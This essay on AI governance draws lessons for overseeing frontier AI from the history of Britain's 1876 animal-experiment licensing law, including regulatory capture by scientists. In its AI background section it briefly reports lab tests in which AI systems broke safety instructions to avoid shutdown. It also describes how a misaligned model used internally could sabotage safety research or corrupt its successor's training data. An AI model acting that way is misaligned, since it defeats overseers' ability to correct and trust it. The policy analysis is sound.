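# How activist pressure on a research field can yield durable oversight institutions for AI: lessons from the regulation of animal experiments

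## Background: animal experiments, frontier AI and the oversight of research

An animal experiment is a scientific procedure on a living animal that may cause it pain, distress or lasting harm. The older name, vivisection, is now used mainly by opponents of the practice. In 1876, after a public campaign, the British Parliament passed the world's first law to regulate such experiments. Scientists in Britain still need a licence from the Home Office, the interior ministry, before they start one. Campaigners now want governments to control another field of research, frontier AI. The term covers the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work that produces them.

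The history of animal experiments bears on whether outside pressure on a research field can leave behind institutions that keep working after press coverage fades, donations fall and the campaigns' founders grow old. Hamilton, in *On the Cruelty to Animals Act, 15 August 1876*, describes a clash between medical scientists who insisted on regulating themselves and animal welfare groups that claimed the public had a right to shape the scientists' work. AI developers and their critics now disagree about much the same thing. But evidence that licensing worked in physiology laboratories is at most weak evidence about whether it would work in data centres.

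"Settlement" here means the rules and institutions under which a disputed kind of research continues, even if the dispute has never ended. Britain has had one for animal experiments since 1876, and people still protest against the experiments.

### What animal experiments are for

British law protects all living vertebrates except humans, as well as cephalopods such as octopuses and squid. It covers any procedure that may hurt the animal at least as much as the skilled insertion of a needle. The Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026) reports 2.54 million such procedures in 2025. Nearly half of them, 1.22 million, were for creating and breeding genetically altered animals, mostly mice. The other 1.32 million were experiments in the ordinary sense. Mice accounted for 56% of these, fish for 16%, birds for 10% and rats for 9%. Cats,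 dogs, horses and primates, which have extra legal protection, made up about 1%.

Basic research made up 54% of the experiments and was most often on the nervous system, the immune system and cancer. Another 26% were applied research into diseases and their treatment. Regulatory tests, which the state requires by law even though it also restricts animal experiments, made up 19%. They are usually done late in development to show that a medicine, chemical or device is safe and effective.

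Universities, companies and public bodies all do this work. Smith, Bussell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Animal research in the UK* that many scientists still consider it essential because the organs of a living body affect one another in ways that no cell culture or computer model yet fully reproduces. In one of their examples, researchers grew replacement gullets from minipig cells but had to implant them in live animals to learn whether they worked, and 63% of the animals survived to the six-month endpoint. People from universities, the national centre for alternatives to animal experiments and the Home Office wrote the paper, so it gives the view from inside the British system.

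The animals' suffering varies widely. The Home Office classed 49% of the 2025 experiments as mild and 29% as moderate, which includes most surgery under anaesthetic with good pain relief afterwards. It classed 1.3%, or about 17,000 procedures, as severe. Most of the rest fell below the legal threshold of harm.

### Abolitionists and reformers

The most common objection to animal experiments is the suffering they cause. The utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham held that the moral question about animals is whether they can suffer, whatever their ability to reason or speak. *Research ethics in animal models* suggests that the first measures to protect animals probably grew from his ideas. *Millions of animals harmed in British laboratories* (2026), a response by the campaign group Animal Aid to the latest official figures, condemns the "level of cruelty and suffering" behind them.

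Other objections do not depend on how much an animal feels. *The Research Defence Society* (Bates, 2017) records that campaigners around 1900 also doubted whether the experiments were necessary and feared that they would lead to experiments on people. Some objected to trading animal lives for human ones at all. In 1910 the astronomer David Gill, defending animal research, invited his audience to ask the mother of a child with diphtheria how many dogs she would give to save the child, and a woman there replied that she would not give one.

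Abolitionists want the research ended, while reformers want it regulated and made less harmful. British campaigners split along this line in 1898, when the council of the National Anti-Vivisection Society voted by 29 to 23 to keep total abolition as its ultimate aim while seeking "lesser measures" from Parliament. Frances Power Cobbe, a leader of the movement, responded by founding the British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection, which demanded an immediate ban on all animal experiments. By 1909 the two camps were holding rival international congresses in England. In Bates's account, the abolitionists had the more consistent position, since a practice that is simply wrong should not be tolerated, but the gradualists feared that demanding a total ban would achieve nothing.

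The 1898 vote shows that someone can hope for abolition and still work as a reformer. In practice, the two camps differ in whether they will accept anything short of a ban. This matters for oversight because a government can respond to reformers by requiring licences or appointing inspectors, while strict abolitionists see a licence as official permission for something that should not happen at all. The campaign against frontier AI is divided in the same way, between people who want the research stopped and people who want it regulated.

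### What frontier AI research consists of

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages that often overlap. Developers first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data. During pre-training, an algorithm uses these data to adjust the strengths of the connections in a neural network, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for example by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Developers alternate post-training with tests for useful skills and dangerous abilities until the model does what they want. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

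A company can release a model by offering it inside a product such as ChatGPT, selling access to it, or publishing its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Once the weights are published, anyone can download them and the company cannot recall them.

A company may also use a model internally long before any release, so an overseer who waited for a product launch would miss this part of the research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists the tasks as writing code, generating training data, evaluating other models and doing safety research. OpenAI, for example, has disclosed that its researchers used its coding system Codex to monitor and debug the training of new versions of Codex. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could use such work to manipulate safety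 research, hide weaknesses in code or corrupt the data that trains its successor. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) judged that governance of internal use appeared to be absent. A year later some laws touched on it, but Charnock and colleagues still found no standard procedure for reporting it.

Private companies produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models that year, those in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13. A small number of firms therefore make most decisions about safeguards and about when a model is fit for release.

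Critics fear three broad kinds of harm, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* labels malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes fraud, cyberattacks and help making biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from false information and faulty code to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks come from widespread use and include lost jobs and weaker human judgement.

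The evidence for these is uneven. Investigators have documented AI-assisted fraud and cyberattacks, but the case for loss of control rests largely on laboratory tests. In some of these tests, AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. In a United Nations (2026) press release, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel, said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Victorian campaigners could cite experiments on particular dogs, whereas critics of frontier AI often have to argue from harms that have not yet happened and that would fall mostly on people outside the laboratory.

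Defenders of animal experiments and of frontier AI both point to medical benefits. The United Nations panel cites AlphaFold, an AI system that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Over three million researchers now use it, and it has aided drug design and vaccine development.

### Four tests of durable oversight

Oversight is durable if it outlasts the campaign that produced it and keeps its legal powers, staff and money when governments change. Durable oversight may still do no good, so the four tests used here are whether an institution has legal power, whether it has independent staff and money, whether it survives after the campaign fades, and whether it has a measurable effect on the research.

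An overseer has legal power when it can forbid something and a court can punish anyone who does it anyway. Under Britain's *Cruelty to Animals Act, 1876* (Irish Statute Book), a person who broke the restrictions on painful experiments faced a fine of up to £50 for a first offence, and up to £100 or three months in prison for a later one. Safety frameworks, the documents in which AI developers state which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them, began without any legal backing. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Most risk management in the industry was still voluntary then, although a few governments had begun to make parts of it law.

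An overseer also needs its own staff and a budget that does not depend on the goodwill of those it checks. Davies and Smakman (2024), in *New rules?*, compared British regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions, and concluded that AI regulators would need independence, adequate resources and a basis in statute. They also wanted regulators and independent bodies to lead the design of safety measures, because companies that set their own tests can game them. In frontier AI, however, the United Nations panel found that companies largely design the methods used to evaluate them, and that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share.

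An oversight body can fail through capture, where a regulator serves the interests of those it regulates, or because it has too few inspectors. Figures in the Animal Rights Library for one year under the 1876 Act show thirteen inspectors responsible for 605 registered places and 13,791 licence holders, or more than a thousand licence holders each. They made 2,850 visits and reported 23 irregularities. So few reports could mean that scientists were obeying the law, or that thirteen inspectors missed much of what happened.

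The licensing system's survival is easier to judge. The First World War took animal experiments off the front pages, many campaign groups suspended their activities, and newspapers later refused to cover the movement because it opposed compulsory vaccination of soldiers. Licensing continued nonetheless, and Friese, Nuyts and Pardo‐Guerra (2019) note in *Cultures of care?* that the licence requirement of 1876 still exists, inside a newer law.

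The hardest test to apply is measurable effect, meaning whether the rules changed the research that scientists did. Nobody can observe the research they would have done without the rules. In animal research, the effect might be fewer experiments, less pain or a change of method. In AI, it might be a model that a company withheld or repaired because an overseer intervened. Totals alone are a poor guide to the effect of rules. The Home Office attributes the number of animal procedures to several influences, including scientific priorities, the economy and new technology.

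The 1876 Act shows how an institution can survive and still do little to restrain the activity it governs. It remained in force for 110 years. Licence holders performed 62,687 experiments in 1919, according to the official return summarised in *Vivisection* (1920). In 1975 they performed 5,379,084, about 86 times as many, a Home Office minister told the UK Parliament. Much of the growth came from the expansion of medical science. *History of animal research*, published by Understanding Animal Research, which supports such research, adds that the Medicines Act of 1968 accelerated the growth by giving clearer guidance on safety tests in animals. Nothing in these figures suggests that the 1876 Act held numbers down, though the total might have been even higher without licences. Bates says the Act did nothing to reduce animal use in its first decades.

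The record on suffering is less clear. As *Making the anaesthetised animal into a boundary object* explains, the Act generally required experimenters to keep an animal under anaesthetic throughout an experiment, and to kill it before it woke if it was likely to be in pain. This may well have spared many animals pain. Yet 58,228 experiments in 1919 were done without anaesthetic. Many experiments of this type were injections, which in the war years had included anthrax, rabies and bubonic plague.

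### Timeline

Most of the British and European dates below come from Smith and colleagues, and the American date comes from *Ethics of animal research in human disease remediation, its institutional teaching*.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1876 | The British Parliament passes the Cruelty to Animals Act |
| 1898 | British campaigners split over whether to accept measures short of abolition |
| 1959 | William Russell and Rex Burch publish the three Rs: replacement of animals by other methods, reduction of the number used, and refinement of procedures to lessen suffering |
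| 1985 | American guidelines tell research institutions to appoint review committees with at least one outside member |
| 1986 | The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act replaces the British law of 1876 |
| 2010 | The European Union adopts a directive on animals in research |
| 2025 | The British government publishes a strategy for replacing animals in science |
| 2026 | The United Nations' scientific panel on AI publishes its first report |

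## How a campaign won Britain's licensing law of 1876

In 1871 no British law dealt specifically with experiments on animals. An Act of 1822 had outlawed cruelty to cattle and other large domestic animals, and Parliament had later extended protection to dogs and cats, but not to frogs, rabbits or guinea pigs. By the end of August 1876, the new licensing law covered all these animals. Campaigners had forced Parliament to take up the issue, but the scientists they opposed shaped much of the law.

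### From a voluntary code to a failed prosecution

Scientists made the first rules themselves. In 1871 a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science drew up a code for physiologists, who study how living bodies work. Under the code, experimenters were to use anaesthetics whenever possible and keep teaching demonstrations painless. Only skilled people with proper instruments and premises were to do painful research, and veterinary students were not to operate on live animals just to improve their dexterity. Nobody was responsible for enforcing the code. Hamilton notes that the physiologist John Burdon Sanderson did not mention it in the *Handbook for the Physiological Laboratory*, which he and three colleagues published in 1873.

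The *Handbook* gave detailed instructions for experiments on live animals to readers whom Burdon Sanderson described as beginners. It offered no guidance on anaesthetics, although its index listed curare, a drug that paralyses an animal without dulling its pain. Burdon Sanderson later explained that physiologists used anaesthetics whenever they could, so their use had been taken for granted. The book was written for members of their own "craft", without other readers in mind. Frances Power Cobbe read it as proof that the danger was "already present and at our doors". Burdon Sanderson thought there were only about fifteen experimental physiologists in the country, so much of the alarm was about how far the practice might spread.

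The British Medical Association invited the French physiologist Eugene Magnan to lecture on the effects of alcohol at its Norwich meeting in August 1874. He injected alcohol and absinthe into the veins of dogs to cause epileptic fits. Doctors in the audience objected, and the president of the Royal College of Surgeons in Ireland cut one dog's restraints and called the magistrates. The *British Medical Journal* remarked that the effects of both drinks on people were already well known. Under the 1871 code, Magnan therefore should not have given the demonstration unless it was painless.

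The Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (RSPCA) prosecuted Magnan and the three English scientists who had arranged the demonstration, but it lost. At the trial in December, the court cleared the Englishmen because they had organised the event without taking part in it. The defeat still helped the campaign because it showed the public how little the existing law could do about a painful experiment, even one with a crowd of witnesses.

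### Cobbe's petition and the argument over principle

A month after the trial, Cobbe presented a petition asking the RSPCA to investigate laboratories and draft a new law. More than 600 people had signed it, including the poets Tennyson and Browning, the Lord Chief Justice and the archbishops of York and Westminster. She asked what others did in private if Magnan felt free to act as he had in front of the press. The RSPCA, which had doctors and scientists among its supporters, agreed to set up a fact-finding committee, but its president disowned Cobbe's efforts in *The Times*. She therefore organised separately, and late in 1875 she and her allies founded what became known as the Victoria Street Society.

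On 2 February 1875 the *Morning Post* printed a letter from George Hoggan, a doctor who had spent four months in the Paris laboratory of the physiologist Claude Bernard. He described animals trying to escape and experimenters who did not care, and other newspapers reprinted the letter widely. Hoggan later called anaesthetics "the greatest curse to vivisectible animals". He meant that they calmed the public more than they relieved the animals, because experimenters often gave too little or let the effect wear off. If he was right, a law requiring anaesthetics would achieve little unless someone checked that scientists used them properly.

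Cobbe set out her moral case that year in an essay, "The Moral Aspects of Vivisection". As Stone explains in *Frances Power Cobbe and the Philosophy of Anti-Vivisection*, much of it answers the utilitarian defence that the pain of some animals prevents greater suffering later. Cobbe replied that this defence works only if the benefit is reasonably certain, there is no other way to get it, and the experimenter keeps the suffering to a minimum. She doubted that any experiment passed, because the pain was real and immediate while the benefit was only possible and might go to people not yet born. She also argued that a utilitarian could not consistently count a dog's pain for less than a human's, and called doing so "Race Selfishness".

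Some of Cobbe's opponents, notably the surgeon James Paget, answered that animals feel pain less acutely than people do. She replied in print in 1882 that physiologists chose animals whose bodies work like ours, because otherwise they would learn little about human beings from the experiments. An animal similar enough to be useful was therefore likely to suffer in a similar way.

She based her position on a basic duty of kindness towards every creature that can feel, which she believed came from God, rather than on adding up pains and pleasures. She also feared that science was displacing religion and would make people less capable of sympathy. Her position was weakest on meat. She condemned hunting as well as vivisection, but defended the humane killing of animals for food because she thought people could not do without meat. Anna Kingsford, another campaigner, was already arguing that they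 could. Stone observes that this objection counts against eating meat but does not justify vivisection.

Charles Darwin shared some of Cobbe's feelings. He subscribed to the RSPCA and had campaigned with his wife against steel traps. In 1875 he wrote that it was "a great crime" to cause an animal suffering in an experiment without full deliberation and a belief that the experiment was necessary, but that it was "mere folly" to hesitate over experiments on insensible animals. He refused to sign Cobbe's petition, partly because it attacked the German pathologist Rudolf Virchow. In a letter to T. H. Huxley of 14 January 1875, Darwin predicted that a "thoroughly unscientific" House of Commons would pass a law strict enough to check or stop the revival of physiology.

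Darwin wanted scientists to propose something reasonable first. Huxley, a biologist and Darwin's best-known defender, agreed in his reply of 18 January 1875 that this was right in itself and also "the best method of taking the wind out of the enemy's sails". He did not trust the wisdom of the Commons either, but he counted on its many fox-hunters to oppose a ban on experiments. He thought bans on hunting, fishing and shooting would soon follow, since the case against those sports was much better.

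Their allies also argued that somebody always has to be the first to try a new treatment. In a Commons debate the following year, recorded in Hansard's *Bill 250 Second Reading*, Sir John Lubbock said that the real choice was between experiments on animals and experiments on people. The chemist and MP Lyon Playfair gave the example of James Simpson, the pioneer of chloroform, who had once wanted to test a new liquid as an anaesthetic by inhaling it in Playfair's laboratory. Playfair made him promise to try it on rabbits first. The rabbits fell unconscious and recovered, but the next morning, when Simpson was about to take it himself, he found them all dead.

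Cobbe's three conditions are harder for basic physiology to meet than for a test like that, whose benefit was definite and close at hand. Nobody could say in advance what use, if any, a discovery about nerves or digestion would have. Whether the law should allow experiments for knowledge alone became one of the main disputes in 1876.

### The rival bills of 1875

Darwin wrote dozens of letters that spring and consulted physiologists, doctors, lawyers and politicians. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Darwin and vivisection*, he was still undecided between a petition and a bill on 11 April, when he learned that a bill based on Cobbe's petition was ready for the House of Lords. His son-in-law, Richard Litchfield, then drafted a bill for the scientists. Lord Henniker presented Cobbe's bill on 4 May, and Playfair presented the scientists' bill to the Commons on 12 May.

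| | Henniker's bill | Playfair's bill |
|---|---|---|
| What it covered | Any vivisection of a living vertebrate for physiological research or demonstration | Any experiment likely to cause pain to a live animal |
| Experiments under anaesthetic | Registered premises only | No licence or registration |
| Experiments without anaesthetic | Personal licence, lasting six months and costing up to £10 | Personal licence, usually for five years, and only if an anaesthetic would defeat the purpose |
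| Who decided | The Home Secretary | The Home Secretary, on an application backed by senior scientists or a university |
| Permitted purposes | Research and teaching | New scientific discovery only |
| Inspection | By the existing inspectors of anatomy | None |
| Maximum penalty | £20 fine | £50 fine or three months in prison |

The restriction to "new scientific discovery" horrified the bill's sponsors. Earlier drafts had allowed experiments on anaesthetised animals for teaching, and Huxley complained that he could no longer use frogs to show students basic physiological processes. Darwin later said that someone had altered the bill by accident, but Playfair insisted that Burdon Sanderson had approved the final wording.

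The historian Richard French, whom Hamilton quotes, thinks the bills had much in common. Both allowed painful experiments under controlled conditions. He attributes their differences mainly to two groups working separately on a complicated problem without precedents, rather than to "deep seated irreconcilable viewpoints" on what to permit. The table supports his view on painful experiments, which both sides accepted under a ministerial licence. Cobbe's side was not asking for abolition at this stage.

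French's explanation is less convincing on experiments under anaesthetic. The Spectator's *The Vivisection-Restriction Bills*, published on 15 May 1875, found one important difference of principle between the bills. Under Playfair's bill, anyone could do any experiment anywhere if he anaesthetised the animal or claimed to have done so. No inspector could test the claim, and the magazine doubted that one scientist would ever give evidence against another. Its editor, Richard Holt Hutton, was a prominent opponent of vivisection, but this was a fair reading of the bill. Playfair's bill would have left each scientist to judge whether his own experiment needed a licence, at a time when critics such as Hoggan were saying that such judgements could not be trusted.

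Hutton's magazine also defended licensing against campaigners who thought a licence meant approval. It argued that the public already approved these experiments by declining to forbid or punish them.

### The Royal Commission and Emmanuel Klein

Neither bill passed. On 24 May the Home Secretary, Richard Assheton Cross, announced a Royal Commission, an official inquiry that takes evidence before Parliament legislates. Its chairman, Lord Cardwell, was a vice-president of the RSPCA. Hutton represented the critics of vivisection on it, while Huxley and the surgeon John Erichsen supplied scientific and medical knowledge. Between July and December 1875 the commissioners questioned 53 witnesses.

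Much of the evidence the Commission heard favoured the scientists. Eminent doctors, including the surgeon Joseph Lister, testified that animal experiments had advanced medicine. John Colam, the RSPCA's secretary, who had led the Norwich prosecution, said he had found no case of wanton cruelty in scientific experiments. This was strong evidence because it came from an opponent, but the RSPCA afterwards asked why the Commission had not called laboratory attendants, who could have described what happened when no visitors were present.

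Emmanuel Klein's testimony badly damaged the scientists' cause. Klein, who had come to London from Vienna, lectured at St Bartholomew's Hospital and had helped write the *Handbook*. He told the commissioners that in his research he used anaesthetics only for his own convenience. He chloroformed dogs so their howling and struggling would not disturb him, and cats so they would not scratch. He never used anaesthetics on frogs. He said he had no regard for the animals' suffering and that an experimenter had no time to think about it. When he saw the transcript, he tried to soften these answers, adding that his experiments were not very painful. The Commission refused to accept the new version as a true record and published both.

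French believes that the Commission would have recommended no regulation without Klein's testimony. Until then, the scientists had argued that their good character qualified them to govern themselves, and distinguished witnesses had vouched for it. Klein had excellent credentials and worked with the leaders of British physiology, so nobody could dismiss him as an amateur. Huxley complained that Klein had "done more for our enemies" than they could have done themselves. James Maden Holt, an MP who wanted painful experiments banned, suspected that Klein was merely more honest than his colleagues, and told the Commons that Klein knew enough English to speak the truth but possibly not enough to disguise it.

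French's claim is plausible but perhaps too strong. Darwin, Huxley and Burdon Sanderson had backed a licensing bill months before Klein spoke, and several physiologists told the Commission they could accept some form of law. The commissioners also gave reasons that did not depend on Klein's evidence. They expected the number of experiments to grow quickly, thought the practice was by its nature open to abuse, and found that existing law did not protect wild animals. Klein's evidence probably did most to discredit the idea of leaving everything to the profession.

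The Commission reported on 8 January 1876. It rejected a ban, predicting that scientists would evade it or move abroad, where the animals would fare no better. It recommended that the Home Secretary license experimenters, set conditions and send inspectors. A scientist threatened with the loss of a licence would have the right to a public inquiry before a judge. The commissioners declined to limit experiments to those with a definite medical use, because they thought medical use would be too hard to assess. Hutton signed the report but added a plea to exempt dogs and cats from all experiments. He wrote that people had trained these animals to obey and trust them, so experimenting on them was a kind of treachery.

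### How doctors changed the government's bill

According to Cobbe's autobiography, as quoted in Understanding Animal Research's *Why the anti-vivisection movement took an absolutist view*, Home Office officials warmly received a deputation from her society on 20 March 1876 and invited the society to suggest provisions for a bill. The bill that Lord Carnarvon introduced in the Lords on 15 May went further than the Commission by requiring every experiment to have a medically useful purpose and banning all experiments on dogs and cats.

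Doctors and scientists then organised. The General Medical Council, which oversees the medical profession, debated the bill for three days, and about 3,500 medical men signed a petition against singling out their profession. Their argument that the bill endangered British physiology had an effect well before the Commons discussed it. Hansard records that on 27 June the campaigner Lord Shaftesbury told the Lords he had reluctantly accepted new words allowing experiments to advance "physiological knowledge". He hoped the new wording would win over the scientists. He called the bill imperfect but said "it was a marvel that they had obtained so much".

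Cross offered the doctors more when the bill reached the Commons on 9 August:

- The ban on using dogs and cats had already given way to a requirement for a special certificate. Now scientists would need that certificate only if they used no anaesthetic.
- The Home Secretary could excuse researchers from registering the place where they worked. Eminent men had complained that registering their homes would be an indignity.
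- The president of a leading scientific or medical body would have to approve each application for a licence before the Home Secretary saw it.
- Nobody could prosecute a licence holder without the Home Secretary's consent.

He also offered to leave cold-blooded animals out of the law, but the final Act excluded only invertebrates, so it still protected frogs.

Playfair now advised doctors to accept the bill. With these changes, he said, it would only require by law what physiologists already did by custom. He warned that if Parliament rejected it, the agitation would grow and scientists would find it harder to get a reasonable law later. Holt saw the same changes as proof that the government had listened to only one side. "No compromise has been offered to the opponents of vivisection," he said. He noted that 146,889 people had petitioned the Commons for total prohibition, and just 1,520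 for restriction.

Judging by those numbers, mass support for abolition helped make it hard for the government to do nothing, but abolitionists had little say in the details because they were asking for something ministers had ruled out. Moderate reformers and scientists negotiated the text, and by August the scientists were much better organised. Parliament was also about to rise for the summer, and Holt said he had no time to move the many amendments he wanted. The bill became law on 15 August, six days after the debate.

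### What the Act required

Under the UK Parliament's *Cruelty to Animals Act*, it became an offence to do any experiment "calculated to give pain" to a living vertebrate unless the experimenter kept to a list of restrictions. "Calculated" here meant likely to cause pain, whether or not anyone intended it. The restrictions were as follows:

- The experimenter had to be seeking new physiological knowledge, or knowledge useful for saving life or relieving suffering.
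- He had to hold a licence from the Home Secretary.
- He had to keep the animal under an effective anaesthetic, for which curare did not count, and kill it before it woke if it was seriously injured or likely to be in pain.
- He could not do the experiment to illustrate a lecture or to practise his manual skill.

A scientist could escape several of these restrictions by obtaining a certificate. One type allowed experiments without an anaesthetic if using one would defeat their purpose. Another let an injured animal wake from the anaesthetic, provided the experimenter killed it as soon as he had his result. Others permitted demonstrations to students on anaesthetised animals, and experiments to check an earlier discovery. Horses, donkeys and mules had the most protection, since any painful experiment on them needed a certificate stating that no other animal would do. No certificate could authorise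 experiments done to practise manual skill, or painful experiments in front of the general public.

The Act divided control between the minister and the scientific establishment. The Home Secretary issued licences for as long as he thought fit, and could attach conditions to them or revoke them. The Act omitted the right to a judicial inquiry that the Commission had proposed. Certificates came from the presidents of about eleven named bodies, such as the Royal Society and the colleges of physicians and surgeons. A professor of medicine or a related subject also had to sign, unless the applicant was such a professor himself. Licence applications needed the same signatures. The Home Secretary could cancel a certificate at any time.

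Any place used for teaching experiments had to be registered, and the Home Secretary could require research laboratories to register too. He had to send inspectors to registered places "from time to time", which let him decide how often they visited. He could also demand reports of results. If someone swore that an unlicensed person was experimenting in an unregistered place, a magistrate could authorise the police to search it.

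The rule on prosecutions limited a tactic that the campaigners had used at Norwich, where the RSPCA had taken Magnan's hosts to court on its own initiative. After 1876 the RSPCA could still prosecute an unlicensed experimenter under the Act, but to prosecute a licence holder it needed written permission from the minister who had issued the licence.

### A painful experiment on a dog in 1877

Suppose that a hospital physiologist in 1877 wanted to measure how a dog's blood pressure responded to pain. An anaesthetic would remove the very thing he was studying. Before he could begin, he had to take these steps:

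1. He had to be looking for something new. If he only wanted to check another scientist's published result, he needed an additional certificate stating that the test was absolutely necessary.
2. He filled in an application for a licence and had it signed by, for example, the president of the Royal Society and a professor of physiology. The Home Secretary then decided whether to grant it, and might insist that he work in a registered laboratory.
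3. He obtained a certificate, signed in the same way, stating that the experiment could not succeed on an insensible animal. Because he was using a dog, it also had to explain why he needed an animal with a similar constitution to a dog or cat, and to state that no other was available.
4. He sent a copy of the certificate to the Home Secretary and waited a week. If the minister did not object, he could go ahead.

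If the same man had kept the dog anaesthetised throughout and killed it before it woke, he could have skipped the third and fourth steps. The extra paperwork gave scientists a reason to choose the less painful method whenever that method could answer their question.

The Act did not require anyone in this procedure to judge whether the likely knowledge was worth the dog's pain. The signatories certified a point of method, that the experiment could not work in any other way. The Home Secretary could choose to weigh the suffering against the benefit. Animal welfare groups had no right under the Act to see the application or comment on it.

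### Why both sides felt that they had lost

Cobbe thought the certificates undid the restrictions. She had wanted full protection for some of the higher animals, and anaesthesia in all experiments, with only tightly controlled exceptions. The Act allowed a scientist to cut open a conscious dog if two senior colleagues signed a certificate and the minister did not intervene. Opponents called the Act the "Vivisector's Charter". George Jesse's Society for the Abolition of Vivisection had objected to licensing from the start.

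Holt gave the most practical version of this complaint during the August debate. He doubted that a busy Home Secretary could judge scientific proposals, and expected him to rely on scientists for advice. He also thought inspection would fail, because an inspector who was a physiologist would see nothing wrong, and experimenters would tell a layman that he was not competent to judge. His prediction about advice came true within a few years, when a scientists' lobby began to review licence applications for the Home Office.

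Scientists had different grievances. The former minister Robert Lowe told the Commons that the only precedents for such a law were measures against body-snatchers. He argued that the bill was illogical as well as insulting. Because the ordinary cruelty law covered only domestic animals, a man who tortured a monkey for amusement would commit no offence, while a doctor who did the same to save lives could go to prison. Lowe wanted a law against cruelty to all animals, with an exception for properly conducted research. Playfair, who supported the bill, agreed that it dealt with "one minute corner" of the cruelty in the world and left sport, farming and slaughter alone.

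Each side had nevertheless gained something. Scientists could continue their work, including experiments on dogs and experiments done only to gain knowledge. The law also protected licence holders from hostile prosecutions. The campaigners had established that a scientist needed the state's permission to hurt an animal. Cross told the Commons that this was a principle from which the country "would never be able to retreat".

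Few of the campaigners were satisfied with winning only a principle. In 1877 Holt introduced another bill to prohibit painful experiments. Hansard's *Bill 7 Second Reading* records him defending it as an attack on "practices and opinions", not on men. The way the doctors had rewritten the government's bill convinced Cobbe that vivisectors would never accept real limits on their work, so she gave up on regulation and began to campaign for abolition.

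## How scientists came to help run the law, 1876 to 1913

In March 1876, before the government's bill reached Parliament, a group of physiologists met at John Burdon Sanderson's house and founded the Physiological Society to protect their interests. Huxley and Emmanuel Klein were among the founders, and Darwin became the first honorary member. Seven years later, several of the same men belonged to a private association that, at the Home Secretary's suggestion, vetted applications for licences under the resulting Act.

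### The policy of silence

The Society soon began to monitor how the Home Office ran the Act, and in spring 1877 it found that officials were refusing and suspending certificates. It decided to approach the Home Secretary directly, and asked the physician Thomas Lauder Brunton to enlist the presidents of the College of Physicians and the General Medical Council. The Home Office lifted some restrictions soon afterwards, according to *Darwin's Revision*, a chapter of the history *Humane Professions* that draws on the scientists' own records.

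The Society said little in public because, Hamilton explains, its members expected the agitation to die down if nobody argued with the campaigners. In July 1881 Ernest Hart, the editor of the *British Medical Journal*, told the Society's committee that it had been silent long enough. Three eminent men then defended animal experiments in the magazine *Nineteenth Century*, and three campaigners replied there the next year. After that the Society again said nothing in public.

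The Society had meanwhile collected evidence for use in private. *Law and the Laboratory* (2021), a study of the Act's inspectors, describes the Society's 1881 survey, which drew replies from thirty of the seventy people contacted. None had ultimately been refused a licence, although some had got one only after long delays and "strong pressure upon the Home Office". Respondents also reported seven refusals of certificates, six harmful delays and five cases in which scientists had been too discouraged to apply. People with a grievance were probably the most likely to reply, but the field was so small, with only 270 experiments in Great Britain that year, that a few refusals could hold up a good part of it.

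### The prosecution of David Ferrier

At the International Medical Congress in London in August 1881, the Scottish researcher David Ferrier argued that different parts of the brain control different functions. The German physiologist Friedrich Goltz disagreed, and had brought a dog he had operated on as evidence. The delegates went to Gerald Yeo's laboratory at King's College to compare the dog with two monkeys that had lost parts of their brains. The French neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot said the monkeys were like his patients in Paris.

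Cobbe compared the medical journals' reports of the debate with the Home Office's list of licences and concluded that Ferrier had lacked the right permits. Her Victoria Street Society prosecuted him that November, but Yeo had done the operations, and Yeo's licence allowed him to keep the monkeys alive afterwards. The court in Bow Street quickly dismissed the case, and the British Medical Association paid Ferrier's costs.

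Richard French thought the trial still gave the campaigners useful publicity. *Darwin's Revision* disagrees, and the doctors' response supports its view. Many had already offered money for Ferrier's defence. The physician Samuel Wilks then proposed spending it on a permanent association to protect all researchers from such attacks, and people who had never experimented on an animal subscribed.

### The Association and the Home Office

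The Association for the Advancement of Medicine by Research began work in April 1882. Darwin had declined to be its president, partly because of his health, but gave £100. The first 52 subscribers gave a total of £1,138, which made the Association much richer than any of its opponents.

In its founding memorandum, the Association said that the scientist himself must decide how to get a result with the least suffering, and offered to help the government administer the law. Within weeks, it wrote to the Home Secretary about licensing. He welcomed the offer, and by December he had proposed to consider only applications that the Association's council had recommended.

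Under this arrangement, a scientist still needed the signatures the Act required. The Home Office then passed his application to the Association, where a sub-committee examined it. If the members had doubts, they kept the application until he had revised it, so the Home Office rarely saw one it might want to refuse. In 1883 one applicant received his licence and a certificate in two days.

Members did not have to stand aside when their own applications came up. When Heneage Gibbes, a former student of Klein's, applied for a licence, Burdon Sanderson and the physician William Jenner signed his form. Both also sat on the committee that then recommended his application. In another case a government inspector objected to a plan for experiments on dogs because he saw no reason to think they would advance knowledge and expected the suffering to outweigh any benefit. The Home Office asked the Association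 for "further observations", the Association sent a letter of support, and the Home Secretary approved the experiments within a week.

The Association lobbied as well as advised. In 1883 it helped oppose a bill to abolish vivisection, and sent a speech by Lyon Playfair to every member of Parliament. It also gave £200 for research to Charles Roy, whose kidney experiments Cobbe had attacked in print.

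It did all this with little publicity. The Home Office marked its letters "Pressing & Confidential". Campaigners found out enough to attack the arrangement repeatedly, but official language stayed vague. In *What We Owe to Experiments on Animals*, Paget (1904) told readers that the Home Office consulted "certain non-official experts" as its private advisers, without disclosing that he was the secretary of their association.

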